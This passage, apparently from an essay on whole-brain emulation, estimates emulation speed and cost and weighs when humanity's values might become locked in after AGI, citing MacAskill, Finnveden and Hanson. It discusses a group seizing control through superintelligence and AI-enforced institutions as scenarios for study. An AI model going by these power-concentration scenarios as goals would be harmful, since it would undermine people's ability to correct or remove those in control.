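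Feng and colleagues used a version of this method. In their model, a message has 76 steps on average to reach its destination, although the shortest delay is one step. Their software sends urgent signals first and uses spare time to send those due later ahead of time. It also bundles them, because the average message is only 357 bytes and a network link works efficiently only with packets of several thousand bytes. The whole simulation ran 59 to 262 per cent faster than it did with the standard way of sending messages.

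A speed-up of 100 is therefore not physically impossible, even though the simple step calculation seems to rule it out. A speed-up of 10 to 30 seems a reasonable hope for a project that can afford at least 100,000 processors. At 25 times human speed, thirty years of thought would take about 14 months. Nobody has come close to this with a whole brain, so plans shouldn't depend on it.

Better hardware would speed up emulation only gradually. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing power has tripled, while the rate at which chips can read memory has grown only 1.6 times and the capacity of the links between chips 1.4 times. At those rates, a tenfold improvement takes about four years for processing, ten for memory and fourteen for links. An emulation that arrives around 2040 could therefore run considerably faster than one built today. But the one-microsecond trip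 across the network may improve more slowly still, because higher link capacity doesn't make a message arrive sooner.

### Simpler models and special chips

The case for very large speed-ups rests on the idea that brains are inefficient computers. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that doing what the brain does takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Fewer than 20 H100s could supply that, while the detailed model needs about 14,000 times as much. But his figure is for performing the brain's tasks with the right software. A program could write essays and solve problems as well as a particular woman without having her memories or changing its mind as she would. His estimate makes it plausible that a model needing less computing exists, but doesn't show how to build one from a scan.

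Using simpler neurons would cut the arithmetic. The simplest spiking neuron needs 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, about 90 to 900 times fewer than the five-compartment one. The neurons' share of each step would fall from 11 microseconds to about a tenth of a microsecond or less. The fly experiments suggest that models with neurons this simple can predict some quick reactions. Simpler neurons don't reduce the number of synapses, though, so the emulation would need as much memory as before, and memory traffic and the network would then limit its speed.

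Simple neuron models may also learn wrongly. Whether a synapse strengthens depends partly on how much calcium enters it, which in turn depends partly on the local voltage. A model with a single voltage for the whole neuron could fire at the right moments and still strengthen the wrong synapses. Longer time steps carry a similar risk. Steps of one millisecond would give the computer ten times as long to calculate each step as steps of 0.1 milliseconds, but some simple neuron models behave differently when the step length changes.

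In distillation, a more radical approach, engineers would record what the full emulation does and train a smaller neural network to do the same. If they could record the signals passing through each brain region, they could train a replacement for each region separately, with a huge amount of data. Training would be slower and more expensive if they could use only what the emulation says and does, because they would have far less data.

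Reproducing someone's next few seconds of behaviour this way is probably feasible. Reproducing how her beliefs change over years is much harder, because the training data would have to include years of her changing her mind. Suppose the full emulation generates this data by running for ten subjective years, which takes two calendar years at five times human speed. A distilled version running at 100 times human speed could then complete thirty years of thought in under four months. The whole process would take about two years and four months, compared with six years for the full emulation to complete the same thirty years of thought.

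That saving is worthwhile only if the distilled version is right about years eleven to thirty, which the full emulation never lived through. Engineers could test it on the first ten years by keeping some recordings out of the training data. For the other twenty, they would rely on a simulation with the same weakness as the language model trained on a diary. Producing the training data would also mean putting a copy of a person through years of experience, perhaps many times, which some people would consider wrong.

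In principle, specialized chips could speed up an emulation without simplifying the person being emulated. *Constructive community race* (2025) cites a machine called neuroAIx that ran a standard model of a small patch of cortex 20 times faster than real time, and a later communication design meant to allow 100 times. That model covers only the tissue under roughly a square millimetre of the brain's surface, so its signals travel much shorter distances than they would in a building full of computers. The largest brain-like system that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Intel's Hala Point, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Going by synapses, a human brain would need about 1,300 such systems.

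Such chips are fast partly because engineers build a particular kind of neuron and synapse into the circuits. Detailed neurons suit them less well, because their voltages change continuously and not only when signals arrive. The update rules would also have to fit the chip, and if designers fixed those rules too early, correcting a mistake could mean making new chips. Ordinary processors are slower, but they will probably run the first emulations because a programmer can change the rules in an afternoon.

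### What a century of thought would cost

At five times human speed, 100 years of thought takes 20 calendar years. At $40,000 an hour, one person's emulation would cost

20 × 8,766 hours × $40,000 ≈ $7 billion

A century of thought would cost $3.5 billion with 10,000 processors and $14 billion with 40,000. Thirty years would cost about $2 billion at the central figure. The cost depends heavily on speed, because the owner must rent the same processors for longer if the emulation runs more slowly. At biological speed, a century would cost $35 billion.

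An hour of an emulation's thought would cost $8,000 at five times human speed, about 40 times what a senior professional charges. The same 20,000 processors could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a large AI model that needs 8 to 16 processors per copy. Nobody would use emulations for ordinary work at that price, so their builders would need another reason to pay for them, such as wanting to know what particular people would come to value.

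The number of emulations that could run at once depends on the world's supply of processors. *Largest AI Data Center* puts it at the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s on 31 March 2026. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, estimates that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continues, the total will be about 50 million at the end of 2026 and 160 million at the end of 2027. One per cent of the world's computing could then run these numbers of emulations, at 20,000 processors each:

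| Date | H100-equivalents | Emulations on 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 20.2 million | 10 |
| End of 2026 | About 50 million | 25 |
| End of 2027 | About 160 million | 80 |

Testing whether copies change their moral views more often than living people do would require 290 emulations. Running them would have taken more than a quarter of the world's computing in March 2026, but would take less than 4 per cent by the end of 2027. Epoch AI, the research institute behind these estimates, adds that the leading AI companies don't use much of the world's stock of processors, so a project might not have to outbid them for every one. That could change after AGI, when AI might earn far more with the same processors.

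Extra processors could run many more copies of the same person, but wouldn't necessarily make any one of them think faster. If a copy's view of punishment depends on her view of free will, she has to settle the question of free will first. Ten copies running for six years at five times human speed would do 300 years of thinking in total, but only 30 years each. They could divide up the reading and report back, which would save time on separate questions, but each would still have to understand the others' arguments before those arguments could change her mind.

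Copies are more useful for exploring different directions from a shared starting point. Suppose one emulation thinks for ten years, and its engineers then save its state and start ten copies, each of which thinks for another twenty. That takes 210 years of thought, compared with 300 for ten separate thirty-year emulations, so copying saves about $6 billion at the central price. The engineers would have ten different conclusions to compare, but they would still wait six calendar years for them.

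## When long-term values would become fixed

A wait of six calendar years matters only if somebody makes an irreversible decision during it. Nobody has shown that humanity's values will become fixed on any particular date. The people who take the danger most seriously describe a series of decisions that could become final at different times, some perhaps before AGI and some perhaps never. An emulation that arrived five years after AGI would probably be too late to influence who controls the first superintelligence, but it might still be early enough to influence a decision about other galaxies.

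### How AGI could make values last

Finnveden and colleagues say a feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a given time if many outcomes were possible before it and far fewer have a real chance afterwards. By this definition, lock-in includes human extinction and also a regime whose leaders could change course at any moment but almost certainly never will. They point out that the definition treats a ruler who freezes his first guess about the good society in the same way as a people who have thought for centuries and are now unlikely to change their minds. Emulated deliberation is supposed to make the second kind of lock-in happen instead of the first.

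To lock in its values, an institution would have to preserve them, keep pursuing them and defend itself. Preserving them is the easiest part, because the institution could store whole digital minds and question them, provided the data survive. People have always lost detail when they passed their values on. For example, nobody can ask the writers of the Bible about a technology that came later.

When a reader asked how much extra storage this would take, Finnveden worked it out. He took a typical failure rate for computer memory, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ errors per bit per day. He then supposed that the computer keeps five copies of every bit and resets them each day to whatever the majority show. The computer loses a bit only if three of its five copies fail on the same day, which has a probability of

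10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³² per day

A petabyte stored this way would have a 99.99 per cent chance of lasting a billion years without error, as long as somebody kept replacing the hardware. Keeping the whole set at five sites, to protect against earthquakes and accidents, brings the total storage to 25 times the original.

Keeping an institution loyal to its stored values is harder than storing them. AI systems could do every job the institution needs without the competing ambitions of human officials. But an AI has to learn about the world to be useful, and what it learns might shift its goals, as happens with people. Besides restarting minds from a saved state, the institution could put each question to many AI systems with different histories and follow the majority. If that failed, it could forbid reasoning about ethics altogether. Finnveden and colleagues know of no convincing objection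 to complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They think the alignment problem is easier here than usual because human-level AI would be enough, and a dominant institution could carry out slow, expensive inspections without having to keep up with rivals.

The argument about defence assumes that most of the world's economic and military power backs the institution. Earlier regimes fell to invaders, successors with other ideas, new technologies and revolts. The Nazi regime, which was meant to last a thousand years, lasted 12. A world government would have no foreign enemies, AI officials wouldn't grow old, and AI soldiers loyal to the institution wouldn't mutiny. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that such a society could last millions of years on Earth. Leaving aliens aside, they think it's more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a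 trillion years.

This doesn't give a precise date. They don't claim that anyone could build such an institution as soon as AGI exists, because developers might need more time to make AI stable in the right ways. They also suggest that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough. The first deadline could therefore fall somewhat before AGI or some years after it.

In a discussion of Finnveden and colleagues' work, Wei Dai asked how much of the future's value would be lost by fixing a civilisation's values. Suppose a civilisation fixes its goal as producing as much happiness as possible. One of its AI systems then finds an argument for a more efficient way to produce happiness, but the argument exploits a flaw in how the systems reason, and the civilisation ends up producing something else. To prevent this, it would have to ban a great deal of reasoning, including much that new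 technology requires. Dai argued that if the only workable way to fix values destroys 99 per cent of what the future could be worth, that loss matters more than whether fixing values is feasible.

Dai's argument should deter careful people from fixing their values. It gives much less reason to hesitate to a ruler who mainly wants to stay in power and doesn't mind a stagnant society. So the argument makes lock-in less likely overall, but it doesn't change the earliest date at which a reckless government could attempt it.

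### Six developments and their timing

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) lists six developments that could give early choices extremely long-lasting effects, but doesn't date them individually. Forethought's shorter version, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at more than one in three. If the explosion leads to explosive technological and industrial growth, MacAskill expects many of the developments to follow in quick succession. The years in this table are rough estimates based on his reasoning and on the assumption that AI speeds up science five to twenty times.

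| Development | Years after AGI when it could begin | Whether people could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| One group gains most of the power | 0 to 3 | Only if the group gives it up or its rivals are still strong enough |
| AI enforces a constitution or treaty | 1 to 10 | Only if the founders allow for changes or an expiry date |
| People choose the values of new beings | Already for AI systems; 10 or more for children | Fairly easily for AI systems that developers can still retrain; hardly at all for adults who grew up that way |
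| People stop dying of old age | 5 to 20, with most effects decades later | Yes, through limits on office and wealth |
| People edit their own values | 1 to 10 for emulations, later for everyone else | Only from a saved copy, perhaps against the person's wishes |
| People settle space | 5 to 30 | Claims near Earth, perhaps; launches to other stars, no |

Power could become concentrated very early, because capabilities would grow so fast during an intelligence explosion that a small lead could become decisive. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, describes how this might happen without a coup. The project that builds superintelligence has to decide whom the system obeys, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. If AI then does nearly all the world's work, the board becomes something close to a world government, and it would decide for itself whether to hand power back. MacAskill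 thinks dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or narcissistic, and they never have to listen to an opposing argument. The project's structure therefore matters before anyone switches the system on.

An AI-enforced constitution would take longer, since its founders need reliably aligned AI and control over the police and army. They would train an AI to uphold the text, store copies of the AI in many places, and reload the original from time to time to check that its successors haven't drifted. MacAskill compares this to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle disputes about the American constitution. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty the same way if each could inspect the other's AI well enough to trust it. Either arrangement could be hard to escape even if everyone living under it came to dislike it.

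Developers already design new beings in the sense that they choose how AI systems behave. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose preferences somebody chose. A dictator whose citizens had been designed to agree with him wouldn't need to watch them. Democracies could face a milder version if each generation gave the next its own opinions, because moral progress may depend partly on young people who don't share their parents' views. Designing children this way would require much better biology than exists now, and the children would then take about twenty years to grow up. An emulation with a ten-year lag could still speak before the first of these children voted.

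Longer lives would probably affect values later than AI would. A ruler could rely on AI systems, which don't age, from the start, but a president who was 50 when AGI arrived might stay influential for decades even with a normal lifespan. Researchers disagree about how much death matters. According to Finnveden and colleagues, the economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But in Sandberg's analysis, the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer if nobody aged.

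Emulation could itself make lock-in easier. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Self-modification is also simplest for digital people, whose beliefs and preferences exist as data that engineers could learn to edit. A believer might make her faith immune to evidence, or someone might come under social pressure to make an approved opinion permanent. The edit could include a wish to keep the change. Engineers could restore an earlier copy, but the edited person might refuse. Before running its first emulation, a project that builds emulations so that people can reflect would need rules about who may edit them.

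### Who gets the stars, and what they do there

The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that captured a large share of that energy could outgrow all the others without fighting them. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies at close to the speed of light. Each spacecraft would carry an AGI and tiny robots that could build an industry on arrival.

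He thinks star systems would more likely than not be easier to defend than to conquer, though he isn't confident. Attackers would have to move resources across many light years in view of the defenders, and a cloud of dust would be enough to wreck a ship travelling at interstellar speeds. If so, the first owners of a star system might keep it indefinitely.

The timing is much less certain than the physics. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that anyone could take Mercury apart for solar collectors within 31 years, because most of the necessary technology doesn't exist. The commenter compares the groups now working on it to a medieval blacksmith hoping to run a modern factory. AI would shorten the work, but mines and launch systems take time to build, as microscopes do. If the commenter is right, the deadline for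 claims in space falls well after the other early deadlines, which gives emulations more time.

Launching a spacecraft at almost the speed of light would go a long way towards deciding who owns its destination, because nobody could overtake it. But the launch could leave open what happens there. The spacecraft MacAskill describes would build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. If the owners designed the machines to wait, people on Earth could keep thinking for as long as the journey took, thousands of years for a distant star, and then send their conclusions. MacAskill also says in a footnote that frozen ownership wouldn't by itself be lock-in, because ideas could still spread between owners.

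### How a short hold on power becomes a long one

The deadline for some decisions may come well before anyone can fix values for good. MacAskill imagines rulers who can be fairly sure of keeping power for ten years and use that time to secure their power for the next 20, then the next 40. He calls this lock-in escape velocity, after the idea that people could live indefinitely if medicine added years to their lives faster than they aged.

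Whether it works depends on how quickly the rulers' risk of losing power falls. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance of losing it in the first ten years, 5 per cent in the next 20, 2.5 per cent in the next 40, and so on. The chance that they never lose power is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81

If the risk instead stays at 10 per cent for each period, the rulers have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and will eventually lose power. MacAskill notes in a footnote that to have any chance of lasting forever, they must make their yearly risk fall faster than one divided by the time that has passed.

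If emulations arrived three years into the first period, the rulers would still be vulnerable, and the emulations' arguments might reach people who could remove the rulers. Forty years later, the same arguments would matter only if the rulers chose to listen. MacAskill thinks reaching this escape velocity is probably already possible, since AGI may be only years or decades away. He even thinks the American founders may have done so. Their constitution has preserved recognisably liberal values for over 250 years, and if the United States led the transition to superintelligence and built AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders would have shaped the very long term. This would be more luck than planning, and it depends on things nobody can yet know.

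### A third of the variance

MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) by about a third. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI taking control from people.

He reaches the figure by judgement and doesn't publish a calculation. He starts from forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction website, which at the time put the chance of AGI at 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. He thinks AGI would more likely than not lead to explosive technological and industrial growth. Power would probably become concentrated, and the people holding it would want to protect themselves against new weapons and rivals. They would also expect to live long enough to benefit. As evidence that they would act on these motives, he cites historical cases including the crusade that wiped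 out the Cathars, Stalin's purges and the Khmer Rouge's ban on religion.

One way to get his figure is to multiply three probabilities. Take 90 per cent for AGI, and suppose 60 per cent for explosive growth after it and 60 per cent for somebody using that growth to fix the future:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.32

If those events settled everything and all other histories settled nothing, the expected variance would fall by about a third. If the last step had a probability of 30 per cent, it would fall by a sixth. The estimate depends mostly on that step, and the evidence for it is the weakest because every past attempt to fix a society's values relied on people who eventually died.

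Removing a third of the variance would also narrow the range of likely outcomes by less than a third. The typical distance between an outcome and the average is the square root of the variance, so it would shrink only to √(2/3), or about 82 per cent, of what it is now. On MacAskill's figures, most of the uncertainty about the future would remain in 2100, which suggests that many of the relevant deadlines fall after this century or don't exist. Some of that remaining uncertainty would concern things nobody decides, though, such as whether there are aliens nearby.

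*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that narrowing the range of futures might hardly change how good the future is on average. Immortality would shape the future, for example, but people who live for centuries might learn from their mistakes and become much wiser. This is a fair warning against treating every early choice as a disaster. There is still reason to think carefully beforehand, because an event can be very important even when nobody yet knows whether it is good, and that is when extra years of thought are most useful.

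### Reasons to doubt the deadline

Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, reviewed an earlier book of MacAskill's and disputed that immortality would lead to fixed values. He argues that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't die either, but it still decays as everything around it changes. Immortality also doesn't let anyone take over the world, since many immortal beings could compete forever, as bacteria have in effect done. Hanson thinks a takeover could happen in only one of MacAskill's scenarios, where a single AI very quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity, and he has long doubted that scenario. Even then, he expects the winner to meet alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

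Firms are an imperfect comparison for AI-run institutions. A firm changes partly because its staff leave and its founders die, whereas an AI-run institution could reload an earlier version of its AI to check the current one. But nobody has demonstrated a learning system whose goals stay stable for even a decade, and Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about this step. The possible arrival of aliens doesn't change the deadline, because a billion years under bad values would be bad enough even if aliens then intervened.

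The evidence on takeover has shifted a little against Hanson since 2022, because METR's findings suggest that AI already speeds up AI research. Those findings don't show that one system could get far ahead of everyone else.

Hanson doesn't think expert deliberation has done much to change people's values, and he doesn't expect it to do much in future. If he is right, emulations could deliberate for a century and produce excellent arguments without having much effect on what people value. He also warns that a central authority strong enough to protect a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could fix values itself. He thinks such authorities would make values converge much faster than competition would. So institutions set up to give emulations time to deliberate could cause values to become fixed sooner.

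Perhaps values never need settling at all. A society could keep revising its views forever, and no generation would have to get the answer right. A reader of Forethought's summary suggested that this might happen without anyone planning it, because competing immortal institutions would go on evolving as living things do. Finnveden and colleagues think a permanently unpredictable future is unlikely, and one reason is simple arithmetic. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that society falls into some state it can't leave, the chance that it does so within a thousand years is

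1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63 per cent

and within five thousand years it is over 99 per cent. A society that wants to stay open therefore has to push that risk towards zero, and it can hardly do so without some lasting rule against lock-in. They suggest an institution that resists every change except those that come from sources people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Under such an institution emulations could take as long as they liked. But living people and AI would have to design it, very likely before any emulation existed, and they would have to decide which sources of change to trust.

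### Values that people may be setting now

AI companies already write documents describing how their models should behave, and train the models accordingly. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* lists projects roughly in order of enthusiasm, and the first is an independent organisation to test the character of AI systems. It would check whether they reason honestly, care about other people and refuse the right requests, and it would hold developers to their published standards. If AI systems come to advise governments and train their successors, choices that a few companies make now could influence values long before anyone has scanned a human brain.

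That doesn't show the choices are permanent. Developers keep replacing their models and can change course each time. If each new generation has an 80 per cent chance of keeping a trait, about a quarter of such traits survive six generations. The risk of permanence grows as AI does more of the training, because the systems might then choose successors that resemble themselves and people might stop checking. Today's models aren't the deadline, but the habits of testing and correction that companies form now could determine how long the choices can still be changed.

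Power granted early may also be hard to take back. A 2015 law gives American citizens and companies the right to own and sell what they extract from asteroids and the Moon. The Artemis Accords, which over 30 countries have signed since 2020, also accept resource extraction and allow "safety zones" around operations in space. These rights are worth little today, and governments could still change them. After an intelligence explosion they might be worth more than Earth's entire economy, and their owners would have the money and the motive to defend them. MacAskill says the relevant governments and companies don't seriously discuss limits on large-scale claims.

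Only living people can do the thinking for these decisions. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, concludes that if lock-in might come later, improving people's values now could lead to better values for millions of years. Emulations can't help improve values now, however short the lag.

### How much thinking fits before each deadline

The reflection formula multiplies the speed-up by the calendar years between the first tested emulation and the deadline. Lags of one, three and ten years cover most of the range that seems plausible if AI can run laboratories well. The deadline could be set, for example, by a struggle over who controls superintelligence three years after AGI, by an AI-enforced constitution after ten years, or by a division of the stars after 30 years.

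| Deadline, in years after AGI | Lag, in years | Calendar years left | Years of thought at 1× | At 5× | At 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 200 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 45 | 900 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 35 | 700 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 1 | 29 | 29 | 145 | 2,900 |
| 30 | 3 | 27 | 27 | 135 | 2,700 |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |

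The 100× column assumes hardware or shortcuts that nobody has demonstrated for a whole brain.

Living people who start at AGI get 3, 10 or 30 years of thought before the same deadlines. An emulation at biological speed always gets less. To get more than a living person, it needs

lag < deadline × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

which at five times biological speed means a lag shorter than 80 per cent of the time to the deadline. For a deadline at three years that is about two years and five months, and for one at 30 years it is 24 years. Slow emulation is therefore compatible with useful deliberation, but only about questions that stay open for decades.

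The table also doesn't allow time for anyone to act on the conclusions. If legislators and voters need two years for that, the ten years of thought in the first row disappear. At the fivefold speed-up, 25 years of thought remain with a lag of three years and a deadline at ten years, and 90 remain with a lag of ten years and a deadline at 30.

Emulations would almost certainly arrive too late to influence the choice of values for the first AGI systems, since someone has to make it before the lag begins. They would probably be too late to influence who governs the project that builds superintelligence, because its members could hardly wait for emulation before deciding whom the system obeys. They would also be too late to change a constitution that AI enforces from the second or third year, unless its founders had given it an expiry date.

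They could plausibly contribute when such a law comes up for renewal, to later decisions about the rights of digital beings, and to the division of the solar system if a treaty has held off claims until then. The strongest case for their contributing is the decision about what to do with resources around other stars, which matters most for the very long term and has no practical need to be hurried. Settlers designed to wait for that decision could receive it by radio.

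These later opportunities depend on what happens in the first few years. A government that secured permanent power three years after AGI could cancel the public debate due in year 30. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that early events close every question by year three, and otherwise the important ones stay open until year 30. With a lag of three years and a speed-up of five, the copies can expect

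0.6 × 135 = 81 years of thought

Cutting the lag to one year raises this to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 145 = 91 years. Keeping the lag at three years but halving the chance of an early closure raises it to 0.8 × 135 = 108 years. The probabilities are invented, but on these dates halving the chance helps more unless an early closure is already less than about 15 per cent likely. The people who could make an early closure less likely would have to act before the first emulation could advise them.
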